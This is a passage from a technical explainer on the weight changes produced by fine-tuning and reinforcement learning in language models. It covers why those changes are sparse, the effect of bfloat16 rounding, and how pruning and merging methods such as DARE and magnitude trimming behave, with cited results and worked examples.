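| *Behavior Knowledge Merge* | Moved by at most 0.00001 | 45.7–96.8% | not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same 16-bit value | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% |

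The changes are spread across many layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly all the weight matrices, except in the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* reports that reinforcement learning also rarely changed the token input and output layers, whereas supervised training changed the output layer substantially.

The updates are also close to full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a few directions would completely describe a low-rank update. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank was at least 99.2 percent of the maximum. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates from every algorithm they tried, including SFT, so full rank is not specific to reinforcement learning.

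Separate runs from one base model tend to change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice by DPO with different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7 percent of the weights. By chance, 36.7 percent of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other, but about 60 percent did. They also compared a DPO run with a run on different data that used PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. PRIME changed 59.1 percent of the weights that DPO changed, against 23.0 percent expected by chance.

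Even when two reinforcement-learning runs change the same weights, they can move them in opposite directions. *Sparsity Curse* compared pairs of reinforcement-learning models layer by layer and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal, so knowing the direction of one update barely helps predict the direction of the other.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The average test score rose from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 for PRIME. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the full run, which is a loose standard because many of the changes from training may be smaller than that. The experiment suggests that the gain did not require updating the frozen weights, but it gives no reason to expect that an engineer can discard the changes to the other weights.

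### Updates that avoid the main singular directions

Fewer changed weights need not mean a smaller effect, since some changes influence a layer's output much more than others. Zhu and colleagues studied this with the singular directions of the weight matrices. A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another, and every matrix is a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the input along one direction v, multiplies it by its singular value σ, and outputs the result along another direction u. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. The principal directions are those with the largest singular values, so inputs along them have the strongest effect on the output.

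Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely rotates the principal directions or changes the singular values, while SFT changes both much more. One comparison used two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning, that had similar scores in mathematics. The pattern also held in agents trained to search the web or write software, and in models trained on human preferences.

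Part of this follows from the size of the update alone. For a group of leading directions, the sine of the largest rotation angle is at most

size of the update / gap between the last singular value in the group and the next one

so any small enough update leaves the principal directions nearly in place. Two models with equal mathematics scores may still have moved very different distances from their base.

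They therefore also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix using only its leading singular directions and called the largest entries in the rebuilt matrix the principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and the smallest weights more often. Rounding could produce both results, because principal weights are often large and a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes.

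In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes, by rotating the coordinates inside the attention layers and, in one layer, also reordering the attention heads. After training, the changed positions in those layers overlapped with those of an ordinary run only at chance level, while the overlap elsewhere stayed high. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But rounding would also reduce the overlap, because reordering the heads moves every weight to a new position and rotating the coordinates changes which weights are small.

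Zhu and colleagues ran a comparison that depends less on rounding. They used reinforcement learning to train with both LoRA and PiSSA, a variant that starts the add-on matrices from the principal directions, at several sizes and learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed earlier at higher learning rates. This supports the view that reinforcement learning works poorly when training concentrates on principal directions. It is less certain whether full training avoids those directions for any reason beyond the small size of its updates.

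### Reinforcement learning or rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues regard sparse weight changes as a property of reinforcement learning, and believe that most weights play almost no part in it. They attribute this to training on answers to which the model already assigns high probability, which requires little change to the model. Gradient clipping and the KL penalty, which discourages drift, seemed to have little effect on sparsity. GRPO left 69.8 percent of the weights unchanged in a run with the KL penalty and 68.8 percent in a run without it.

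The source of the training data made a larger difference. When the researchers trained a mathematics model by SFT on its own correct answers, 91.2 percent of the weights stayed the same. DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7 percent unchanged. These comparisons mix released models with the researchers' own runs, so other settings may also have differed, but they show that supervised training can change few weights and that preference training can change most of them.

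Most weights take part in training in the sense that they receive gradients, which the optimizer uses to determine which way to move each weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with GRPO and found that about 99 percent of the weights received a nonzero gradient at every step, yet about 99 percent kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next.

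Both can be true because training normally keeps two copies of the weights. The optimizer updates a precise 32-bit copy, and the model computes with a rounded 16-bit copy. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradients. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003. A change usually has to reach about 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its rounded value. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, or around 13 steps in the same direction. In the five models, 95 to 98 percent of the weights were large enough that one typical step was unlikely to change their rounded values.

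Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same updates at several precisions. They wanted to send only the changed weights from the machines that train a model to the machines that generate its answers. In one GRPO run on a 30-billion-weight model, the share of weights that changed per step was:

| Format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit, ten digit bits (FP16) | 2.43% |
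| 16-bit, seven digit bits (bfloat16) | 0.61% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

Four other reinforcement-learning setups gave similar results for 32-bit weights and bfloat16. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their whole training runs entirely in 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but no sparsity remained. The zeros therefore come from rounding, and the model does not need them to learn the task.

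Rounding can only be part of the explanation, because supervised fine-tunes in the same format usually have few unchanged weights. The updates must also be small. Miahi and Belilovsky found that higher learning rates reduced sparsity, but that reinforcement learning became unstable above about 0.000005. Supervised training is usually stable at higher rates. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared.

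Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that finite precision and small steps do not explain why some weights stay unchanged for a whole run. The 32-bit copy accumulates changes too small to show in the 16-bit copy, so repeated updates in the same direction would eventually show there too. Over 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight that always moved the same way would change by 0.0012. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 20 times the gap between neighboring 16-bit values. A weight that ends at its old value must therefore have received updates that were unusually small or mostly canceled out. They attribute this to a lasting bias in where training makes visible changes. In five runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, the changed weights formed the same stripes along rows and columns of the matrices.

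Canceling updates alone could still leave many weights unchanged. If each update were equally likely to go up or down, a weight would typically move by the learning rate times the square root of 400 after 400 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that is 0.00006, about the gap between adjacent stored values near 0.01. At 0.000001, another common learning rate, it is 0.00002, and most weights near 0.01 would round back to their starting values. This rough calculation ignores any consistent direction in the gradients, but it shows that high sparsity does not require training to avoid particular weights. The stripes are better evidence of a bias, though they don't measure how much of the sparsity it causes.

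Sparsity is probably a common result of small updates and low-precision storage. Reinforcement learning often produces small updates because it uses low learning rates and trains on the model's own answers. Longer training can reduce this sparsity. Zhu and colleagues found that two models trained for a long time on a broad mixture of tasks kept only 38.4 and 36.3 percent of their weights unchanged, compared with 45.5 to 53.8 percent for three other reinforcement-learning models from the same base. In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run, however, sparsity fell at first and then leveled off near 80 percent.

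### Consequences for pruning

Suppose two fine-tuned models have 1,000 weights each. Supervised training changed 900 weights in one, and reinforcement learning changed 200 in the other. A rule that drops 90 percent of all weight differences at random leaves about 90 changes in the supervised model and only about 20 in the reinforcement-learning model. A rule that keeps the largest 20 percent removes 700 changes from the supervised model but none from the reinforcement-learning model, where the differences it drops are already zero. If the rule then divides the remaining differences by the density of 0.2, it multiplies every reinforcement-learning change by five even though it removed none.

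A drop rate that worked on a dense weight difference may not work on a sparse one. In the coding agent, 3.2 percent of the weights changed by more than the tolerance, so a rule that keeps the largest 20 percent of differences would keep all of those changes.

Rounding also affects which changes look large. A weight near 0.1 can change only in steps of about 0.0005, while a weight near 0.001 can change in steps of about 0.000008. If training moves the larger weight by 0.00025, just over half a step, the stored value rounds to a full step, almost twice the original change. Keeping only the largest weight differences therefore tends to favor changes to large base weights, partly because the number format cannot represent smaller changes there.

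Saving the merged model in bfloat16 also rounds its weights. Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight by exactly one gap between neighboring bfloat16 numbers. A merge with λ = 0.4 moves it less than halfway across that gap, so rounding returns it to its base value. With λ = 0.6, rounding takes it to the fine-tuned value. Plain scaling therefore can't shrink such a change, and a merge meant to shrink every change may drop some and keep others whole. Saving the merged weights in 32-bit form avoids this but doubles the file size.

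Before choosing a drop rate, an engineer should count the entries of δ that are exactly zero and work out what share of the nonzero entries the rule would remove. If δ is computed from the original 32-bit weights, that count may be close to zero even for a model trained by reinforcement learning. In that case, the same drop rate will remove many tiny changes that the 16-bit files do not contain.

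## Random dropping with rescaling (DARE)

DARE, short for Drop And REscale, drops entries of the weight difference at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Random dropping cannot target the changes that damaged general ability, and the enlargement keeps each layer's average output equal to the fine-tune's. With λ = 1, an engineer therefore has little reason to expect DARE to recover lost abilities.

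### The procedure

For a drop rate p, *Language Models are Super Mario* defines the rule in four steps:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the weight difference δ.
2. Set each entry of δ to zero with probability p, deciding independently for every entry.
3. Divide every remaining entry by 1 − p.
4. Add the result to the base weights.

An engineer can also multiply the result of step 3 by λ before adding it. At p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain, each at ten times its original value.

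Dropping an entry from the weight difference returns that weight to its base value, not to zero. Applying the same dropping to the fine-tuned weights themselves, at a rate of only 0.1, reduced WizardMath-13B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 64.22 to 0.38 percent.

The four-weight layer used earlier illustrates the rule. Its differences are +0.04, −0.01, 0 and −0.08, and its inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 1. Its output is 1.00 in the base and 0.94 in the fine-tune. Only three of the differences are nonzero, so at p = 0.5 there are eight equally likely results. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, which is 0.09 for the fine-tune.

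| Nonzero entries kept | Output | Distance from the base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.160 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.04 | 0.082 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.92 | 0.179 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.161 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.180 |

The eight outputs in the table average exactly 0.94, but a single run of DARE produces only one of them, and none equals 0.94.

### Why the average output does not change

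One output of a linear layer is the sum of (bⱼ + δⱼ) × xⱼ over its inputs xⱼ. After DARE, entry j is zero with probability p and δⱼ / (1 − p) otherwise, so its average value is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δⱼ / (1 − p) = δⱼ

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average output equals the fine-tuned model's output. Without step 3, the average change in the output would shrink to (1 − p) times its original size.

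*Language Models are Super Mario* offers this as a rough proof of why DARE works, but the proof covers only one linear layer with a fixed input. In a whole network, the random error from one layer passes through nonlinear functions into the next, so the average output may no longer match the output of the original fine-tuned model.

### How far the merged model moves

The results in this subsection follow from the definition of the rule and are not experimental findings. Each entry keeps its average value but gains a variance of

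(1 − p) × (δⱼ / (1 − p))² − δⱼ² = p / (1 − p) × δⱼ²

The expected squared distance from the base is the sum of the expected squared entries:

Σ (1 − p) × (δⱼ / (1 − p))² = (length of δ)² / (1 − p)

In a model with billions of weights, the actual distance will be close to the square root of this figure unless a few huge entries dominate. The table gives distances as multiples of the length of δ, the distance between the base and the fine-tune.

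| Drop rate | Kept entries multiplied by | Distance from the base | Distance from the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.16 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.47 | 4.36 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 9.95 |

With λ = 1, a DARE merge is the fine-tune plus random noise that averages to zero, so on average it does not move the model towards its base. At p = 0.9, the noise is three times as long as the weight difference, and the merged model lies about 3.2 times as far from the base as the fine-tune does.

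Choosing a smaller λ brings the merged model closer to the base. The merge equals a plain merge at strength λ plus noise, and its distance from the base is λ / √(1 − p) times the fine-tune's distance. At p = 0.9, the merged model is closer to the base than the fine-tune is only if λ is below 0.32. Leaving out the rescaling has the same effect as setting λ = 1 − p, which at p = 0.9 gives a plain merge at one-tenth strength plus noise.

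Wherever a loss curves upwards, random noise around a point raises the average loss, so DARE does worse on average than plain scaling with the same λ. This applies to the losses on both general tasks and the target task.

The earlier two-weight quadratic example shows an extreme case. With p = 0.5 and λ = 1, DARE either doubles or removes each change. The target loss is then always 1.8, the same as the base model's, so the merge loses the whole gain from fine-tuning. The general loss averages 2.4, compared with 2.2 for the fine-tune, so the damage doubles on average. Large networks usually do much better because errors in different weights can offset one another, which cannot happen in the example because each weight affects the loss separately.

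### How the errors cancel in a wide layer

In a real layer, each output adds up thousands of contributions cⱼ = δⱼ × xⱼ. The fine-tune changes the output by their sum, and DARE adds an error with a standard deviation of

√(p / (1 − p) × Σ cⱼ²)

In a layer with 4,096 inputs whose contributions to the change in the output are equal in size, the error at p = 0.9 is typically 3 × 64 = 192 times one contribution. If the contributions all have the same sign, the change is 4,096 times one contribution, so the error is less than 5 percent of the change. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the change is typically only 64 times one contribution, so the error is about three times as large as the change.

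This difference may matter for general ability. Training adjusts the weights together to change the model's outputs on the target task, so their contributions probably tend to add up there. They are less likely to add up on unrelated text. DARE could therefore preserve the gain on the target task while disturbing other behavior more than the fine-tune did. This is an inference from the formula, and tests that score only the target task cannot detect such a disturbance.

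### The original experiments

In its single-model tests, *Language Models are Super Mario* adds each fine-tuned model's pruned weight difference to its own base, which is merging back with λ = 1. The models were public ones for following instructions, mathematics and programming, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The paper classes all of them as supervised fine-tunes, but the developers of the WizardMath models also used reinforcement learning, so the weight differences for those models combine the effects of both. The researchers tried drop rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and then 0.99.

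Most models could lose 90 percent of their changes with little effect on the tasks they were trained for. WizardMath-70B still performed well with 99 percent dropped, but the 7B and 13B versions failed. Larger models usually tolerated higher drop rates, as expected if errors cancel, since larger models have wider layers. However, WizardLM-70B, an instruction-following model, did much worse with 90 percent dropped on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The researchers suggest that following varied instructions depends on more of the changes than mathematics does.

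They also compared the models' internal activations before and after dropping. For WizardMath-7B on GSM8K with rescaling, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way, stayed above 0.95 in every layer with 90 percent of the changes dropped. Without rescaling, it fell to about 0.85 with 50 percent dropped and 0.68 with 90 percent dropped. Test scores usually fell too, noticeably at drop rates of 30 or 40 percent.

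The paper treats the low similarity as a failure because its aim was to reproduce the fine-tune. Merging back is partly meant to move the model away from the fine-tune. Dropping 90 percent of the weight differences without rescaling is, on average, a merge at one-tenth strength, so the activations should resemble the base model's. A rescaled merge that closely reproduces the fine-tune's activations will probably also reproduce its faults, at least on similar inputs. The experiments did not test whether either version recovered general ability.

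### Failure at high drop rates

Much of the interest in high drop rates comes from the storage they save. A company that serves many fine-tunes of one base can store the base once, plus a small file for each fine-tune. *DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reduced the stored difference for BERT, a small text encoder, from 417.7 to 11.4 megabytes by dropping 99 percent of it. A merged model doesn't save storage this way, because its weights are stored in full.

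They pointed out that an unchanged average output does not limit the error in a single merge, and they derived a bound on that error. For drop rates above one half, with probability at least 1 − γ,

error in one output ≤ √(2p / (1 − p)) × √(Σ cⱼ²) × √(ln(2/γ))

The bound grows with the drop rate in the same way as the standard deviation above. It also grows with the size of the contributions, so large weight changes or large inputs make DARE less reliable.

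Their simplest remedy, DAREx-q, divides the kept entries by a number q larger than 1 − p. In the merging formula this is ordinary DARE with

λ = (1 − p) / q

The remedy therefore works by using a λ below 1. For BERT with 99 percent of the weight differences dropped, the best q was about 0.018 (λ ≈ 0.56) on CoLA, a grammaticality test, and about 0.033 (λ ≈ 0.30) on SST-2, a sentiment test.

A short calculation shows why such values make sense. Let h = Σ cⱼ be the change the fine-tune makes to one output. The λ that minimizes the expected squared error in reproducing that change is

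λ = h² / (h² + p / (1 − p) × Σ cⱼ²)

If thousands of contributions have the same sign, the best λ is close to 1 and the standard rescaling is nearly right. If their signs are random, h² is typically about as large as Σ cⱼ², and the best λ falls to about 1 − p, which means no rescaling. The values for BERT lie between these extremes.

Deng and colleagues chose q either by picking the value that scored best on labelled validation examples or by picking the value that changed the last layer's outputs least on a batch of unlabelled text. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for four mathematics models, with one q per model chosen on labelled data. Each score is for a single model merged back into its own base. Only WizardMath-7B is known to have had reinforcement learning as well as supervised training.

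| Model | No dropping | DARE, 95% dropped | DAREx-q, 95% dropped | DARE, 99% dropped | DAREx-q, 99% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel-7B | 58.32 | 37.30 | 47.20 | 0.00 | 20.20 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.50 | 58.22 | 59.05 | 0.00 | 34.87 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.90 | 47.10 | 49.81 | 0.00 | 35.63 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.00 | 0.00 | 30.70 | 0.00 | 19.17 |

When standard DARE dropped 99 percent of the weight differences, all four models scored zero. With the adjusted rescaling factor, they kept about 35 to 65 percent of their original scores. The method that needs no labelled data did about as well. Choosing a separate q for each layer helped the encoders but made little difference to the mathematics models. It raised BERT's score on SST-2 from 85.64 to 89.60, compared with 90.25 without dropping.

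At such drop rates, the score can depend on which weight differences are randomly dropped. On MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases, BERT's score with standard DARE had a standard deviation of 6.07 points over four runs. An engineer who tries several random masks and keeps the best merge should therefore check it on fresh data, because chance may account for much of its score.

Their other remedy is an optimizer, AdamR-L₂, that pulls weights towards their base values at every training step, rather than towards zero as ordinary weight decay does. This keeps the weight difference small and spread out. With 99 percent of the difference dropped, BERT trained this way scored 88.17 on SST-2 and 57.24 on CoLA, compared with 51.00 and 4.25 after ordinary training. Both AdamR-L₂ scores were within about two points of those from the same model with nothing dropped.

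Neither remedy is designed to restore general ability. DAREx-q sets its rescaling factor by how well the merged model performs the target task or matches the fine-tune's outputs. AdamR-L₂ might reduce forgetting by keeping the model near its base, but it is applied during training, so it cannot help once a reinforcement-learning run has finished.

### Large changes and the wrong base

DARE can also fail at low drop rates if the weight changes are large. *Language Models are Super Mario* showed this with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model fine-tuned from CodeLlama-13b-Python. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on 500 billion tokens of mostly code. When the researchers calculated the weight difference from Llama-2-13b instead, dropping only 10 percent of it reduced the model's scores on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, from 63.41 and 55.4 percent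 to zero.

Measured from the correct base, most changes were within 0.0002. Measured from Llama 2, many were above 0.01. The variance formula shows why this matters more than the drop rate:

- Correct base, p = 0.9: typical noise of up to 3 × 0.0002 = 0.0006 per weight
- Wrong base, p = 0.1: typical noise of at least 0.33 × 0.01 = 0.0033 per weight

Using the wrong base therefore adds more than five times as much noise, even though DARE drops only a ninth as many entries. The paper's rule of thumb is that DARE works when the weight changes are within about 0.002.

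Deng and colleagues found a similar case in MetaMath-llema-7B, whose training included a large collection of mathematical texts. Its weight changes had an average size of 0.017, versus 0.00072 for MetaMath-7B. Its GSM8K score fell from 64.5 to 51.0 when 10 percent of the changes were dropped at random, and to zero at 30 percent. Without rescaling, the scores were only slightly higher, at 52.5 and 6.5. Dropping the smallest 30 percent of changes instead of a random 30 percent gave a score of 61.0.

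Reinforcement-learning runs should usually meet the size condition. In the earlier calculation, even a weight that moved in the same direction for 400 steps changed by only 0.0012. But the engineer must subtract the model that reinforcement learning started from, because subtracting the raw pretrained model would make DARE add noise to the changes from instruction tuning as well.

### What happens to the loss

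Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, tried to explain DARE by its effect on the loss instead of on the layer outputs. When the weights change slightly, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each weight's change times its gradient, the slope of the loss in that weight. DARE's errors average zero and do not depend on the gradients at the fine-tuned model, so over many weights the products nearly cancel. The researchers added up such products along the path from the fine-tuned model to the merged one and concluded that the loss stays about the same on any dataset.

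This holds only to first order. Once the weights start to move, the gradients depend on which entries DARE dropped, and the errors and gradients are no longer independent. For a quadratic loss, the exact average change is

½ × p / (1 − p) × Σ Hⱼⱼ × δⱼ²

where Hⱼⱼ is the curvature of the loss in weight j. The change is positive if the loss curves upwards, and at p = 0.99 it is 11 times as large as at p = 0.9. This helps explain why models that tolerate a drop rate of 0.9 can collapse at 0.99.

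Even the first-order argument suggests that DARE won't help with merging back. If DARE leaves the fine-tuned model's loss unchanged on every dataset, its loss on general tasks is unchanged too, so the damage from fine-tuning remains.

Tang and colleagues also generalized the rule. They multiply the randomly chosen entries by a factor k and the others by (1 − kp) / (1 − p), which keeps the average the same. DARE is the case k = 0, while k = 1 leaves δ unchanged and adds no noise. The variance is (1 − k)² × p / (1 − p) × δⱼ², so halving the chosen entries creates a quarter of the noise that dropping them does. When k and p were small, the edited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct performed almost as well as the original.

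In a further test on GSM8K, they chose the entries by a fixed property instead of at random. They tried six values of k from 0.5 to 1.5:

| How they chose the entries to multiply by k | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 75.4–76.4% |
| All negative changes | 74.2–76.0% |
| All changes whose product with the gradient is negative | 0–26.8% |

Treating increases and decreases in the weights differently did almost no harm, so randomness is not essential. Selecting weight differences by their product with the gradient ruined the model, because the errors could no longer cancel. The researchers take this as support for the first-order account, but that account fits only half of the results. To first order, values of k above 1 should have lowered the loss, but accuracy still fell to 0.15 percent or zero. With so many aligned errors, the weights had probably moved too far for the first-order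 approximation to hold.

### A direct test of recovery at full strength

Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, tested whether DARE restores general accuracy. Their model, Laya, is a 421-million-weight encoder that answers multiple-choice questions in one pass. They trained four specialists by supervised fine-tuning, each with an extra skill such as ignoring misleading instructions in the text. They then subtracted a plain fine-tune from each specialist and added all four differences to it at once.

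At λ = 1, this sum lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points. Before running the experiment, they predicted that DARE would recover at least 3 of those points. The table gives the change in general accuracy relative to the plain fine-tune and the average share of the specialists' gains that survived.

| λ | Drop rate | Rescaling | General accuracy | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | – | +1.7 | 52% |
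| 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes | +1.7 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Yes | +1.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | – | −9.0 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | −9.6 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | −9.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.9 | No | +0.2 | 22% |

DARE recovered no general accuracy at λ = 1. General accuracy returned with a smaller λ or without the rescaling, both of which bring the merged model closer to the base model. Plain scaling at λ = 0.25 kept more than twice as much of the fine-tuning gain as dropping without rescaling, and it also had higher general accuracy. The two merges have different average strengths, though, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping.

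Dropping also did little harm in this experiment. At λ = 0.25, all three drop rates gave nearly the same results, and at λ = 1 DARE lowered general accuracy by at most 0.6 points compared with the plain sum, so the noise evidently cancelled well in this model. Part of the loss at λ = 1 may come from interference between the four specialists, which would not occur with a single fine-tune, and none of the specialists was trained with reinforcement learning. Even so, the results are consistent with the derivation about which settings can restore general accuracy.

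### When most entries are already zero

A weight difference from reinforcement learning often consists mostly of zeros, and dropping a zero has no effect. The distances derived above stay the same, because zeros add nothing to the length of δ before or after the drop. However, there are fewer nonzero entries whose errors can cancel.

This example again uses a layer with 4,096 inputs, in which the contributions of the changed weights to one output all have the same size and sign. The table shows the typical error as a share of the change in that output.

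| Weights changed in training | Changes left at p = 0.9 | Error at p = 0.9 | Error at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (4,096) | about 410 | 5% | 16% |
| 50% (2,048) | about 205 | 7% | 22% |
| 20% (819) | about 82 | 10% | 35% |
| 3.2% (131) | about 13 | 26% | 87% |

The last row uses the share of weights that changed in the coding agent described earlier. At p = 0.9, only about 13 nonzero changes per output would remain, each multiplied by ten. If their contributions had mixed signs, the errors would be larger relative to the total change. The number of changes per output also varies, because training often concentrates them in certain rows and columns. A drop rate that is safe for a dense supervised fine-tune may therefore be too high for a sparse reinforcement-learning one.

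*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* reports one result consistent with this concern for models trained by reinforcement learning. Adding DARE to a plain merge of three agents built on Llama-3.2-3B lowered instruction-following accuracy from 68.8 to 59.1 percent. For agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was under half a point. Both tests combined several agents, so they don't show what DARE would do to one agent merged back into its base.

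DARE may also have an advantage over plain scaling when the differences are sparse and rounded. As explained earlier, saving a plain merge in bfloat16 erases every one-step change if λ is below one half. DARE with p = 0.7 and λ = 0.3 multiplies each surviving entry by exactly 1, so it keeps about 30 percent of the one-step changes whole, which on average gives the intended strength. This advantage comes from rounding and disappears if the engineer saves the merged model in 32-bit form.

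## Dropping by size: magnitude trimming and DELLA

DARE drops entries of the weight difference at random, each with the same probability regardless of size. Magnitude trimming always keeps the largest entries. DELLA also drops entries at random, but is more likely to keep larger ones.

### Keeping only the largest changes

Trimming, the first step of TIES-Merging, keeps the k percent of entries in δ with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. It does not rescale the kept entries, so with λ = 1 every weight in the merged model has either its base value or its fine-tuned value. Dropping any nonzero entry therefore brings the merged model closer to the base than the fine-tune is, whereas DARE with λ = 1 moves it further away.

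Yadav and colleagues recommend k = 20 and λ = 1 when there is no held-out data for choosing them. They chose these values using (IA)³, which trains a small set of multipliers on a model's activations and leaves the original weights unchanged, and then applied the same values to fully fine-tuned models.

The drawback of trimming is bias. Suppose training raised 200 weights by 4 and 800 weights by 1, and all 1,000 feed one output through inputs equal to 1. The output rises by 1,600, but keeping only the largest 20 percent of the changes leaves a rise of 800. Every dropped change would have raised the output, so the errors can't cancel as DARE's largely do in a wide layer.

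The trimmed difference is still 89 percent as long as the original, because the large entries make up most of the sum of squares. Plain scaling with λ = 0.5 also leaves a rise of 800, but its difference is only half as long as the original. If damage to general abilities grows with distance from the base, scaling is the better choice in this example. Trimming would be better if the 800 small changes contributed nothing to the target task, because it would then keep the whole gain.

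Yadav and colleagues reversed the signs of some of the changes in (IA)³ models for eleven tasks. Performance fell steadily as they reversed more of the largest 20 or 30 percent, while reversing the smallest 70 or 80 percent had little effect. Small changes therefore seem to matter little, but the test doesn't show that large changes matter more than their size would suggest, because reversing a large change also moves a parameter further than reversing a small one.

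In large language models, the small weight changes do seem to matter. In *DPPA*, Zhu, Xia and Zhang (2024) pruned three models built on Llama 2, merging each back into its base separately. They treat all three as supervised fine-tunes. The table gives the percentage of the unpruned model's score that each pruned model kept, averaged over two tests per subject.

| Drop rate | Mathematics, trimming | Mathematics, DARE | Finance, trimming | Finance, DARE | Law, trimming | Law, DARE |
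|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 95.7 | 116.0 |
| 0.8 | 80.1 | 87.4 | 71.0 | 84.0 | 114.0 | 79.9 |
| 0.9 | 53.4 | 73.4 | 54.7 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 69.3 |

Keeping only the largest 20 percent of the weight differences lowered the mathematics score by a fifth and the finance score by more than a quarter. In law, trimming did better than DARE at high drop rates, and some pruned models beat the unpruned one. The researchers suggest that the law model was weak to begin with, so almost any change to its weights could help.

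On GSM8K, the mathematics model scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher with trimming than with DARE at every drop rate from 0.1 to 0.6. It scored higher with DARE from 0.7 upwards, by 15.5 points at 0.9. The bias would produce this pattern. Trimming removes only tiny changes at low drop rates, while DARE also removes some large ones, but at high drop rates trimming removes so many changes that their combined effect is large.

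Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, report another one-model merge, using a Llama-3.1-8B specialist not identified in their results table. They merged only the feed-forward layers. The base model averaged 60.0 on six benchmarks, and adding the full weight difference raised this to 65.0. Keeping only the largest 5 percent or so of the changes gave 61.8, just over a third of the gain. Most of the loss came from GSM8K, where the score fell from 71.8 in the unpruned merge to 59.0, while two of the other five scores rose by 0.4 and 0.6 points.

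### Why flat rescaling fails

Since DARE depends on rescaling, it might seem natural to rescale a trimmed difference in the same way. *Language Models are Super Mario* reports what happens when 7B models lose the smallest 70 percent of their changes and the kept entries are divided by the density, 0.3:

| Test | Trimmed | Trimmed and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 43.85 | 10.61 |
| GSM8K | 46.70 | 0.37 |
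| HumanEval | 21.34 | 3.05 |

Dividing by the density works after random dropping because the surviving entries are a fair sample of all the entries. It overcorrects after magnitude trimming, which keeps only the largest entries. In the 1,000-weight example, the largest 20 percent supply half of the total change, so doubling them would restore the output. Dividing by the density of 0.2 multiplies them by five, which makes the total change 2.5 times its original size.

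| Treatment of the weight difference | Change in output (fine-tune = 1) | Distance from the base (fine-tune = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest 20%, no rescaling | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Keep the largest 20%, multiply by 1.12 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Keep the largest 20%, multiply by 2 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| Keep the largest 20%, multiply by 5 | 2.50 | 4.47 |
| DARE with a drop rate of 0.8 | 1.00 on average | about 2.24 |

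Multiplying all the kept weight differences by the same factor is equivalent to changing λ. The 7B models that failed were therefore ordinary trimmed merges with λ = 3.3, which made their largest weight changes more than three times as large as in the fine-tuned model.

Rescaling by a smaller factor can help. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged image classifiers for eight tasks after keeping only the largest changes in each weight matrix. Average accuracy was 71.1 percent when they divided the kept changes by the density, 86.8 percent without rescaling, and 90.8 percent when they restored each matrix's difference to its original length. In the 1,000-weight example, restoring the length means multiplying by only 1.12. Because they merged several models, the result may partly reflect the balance between tasks.

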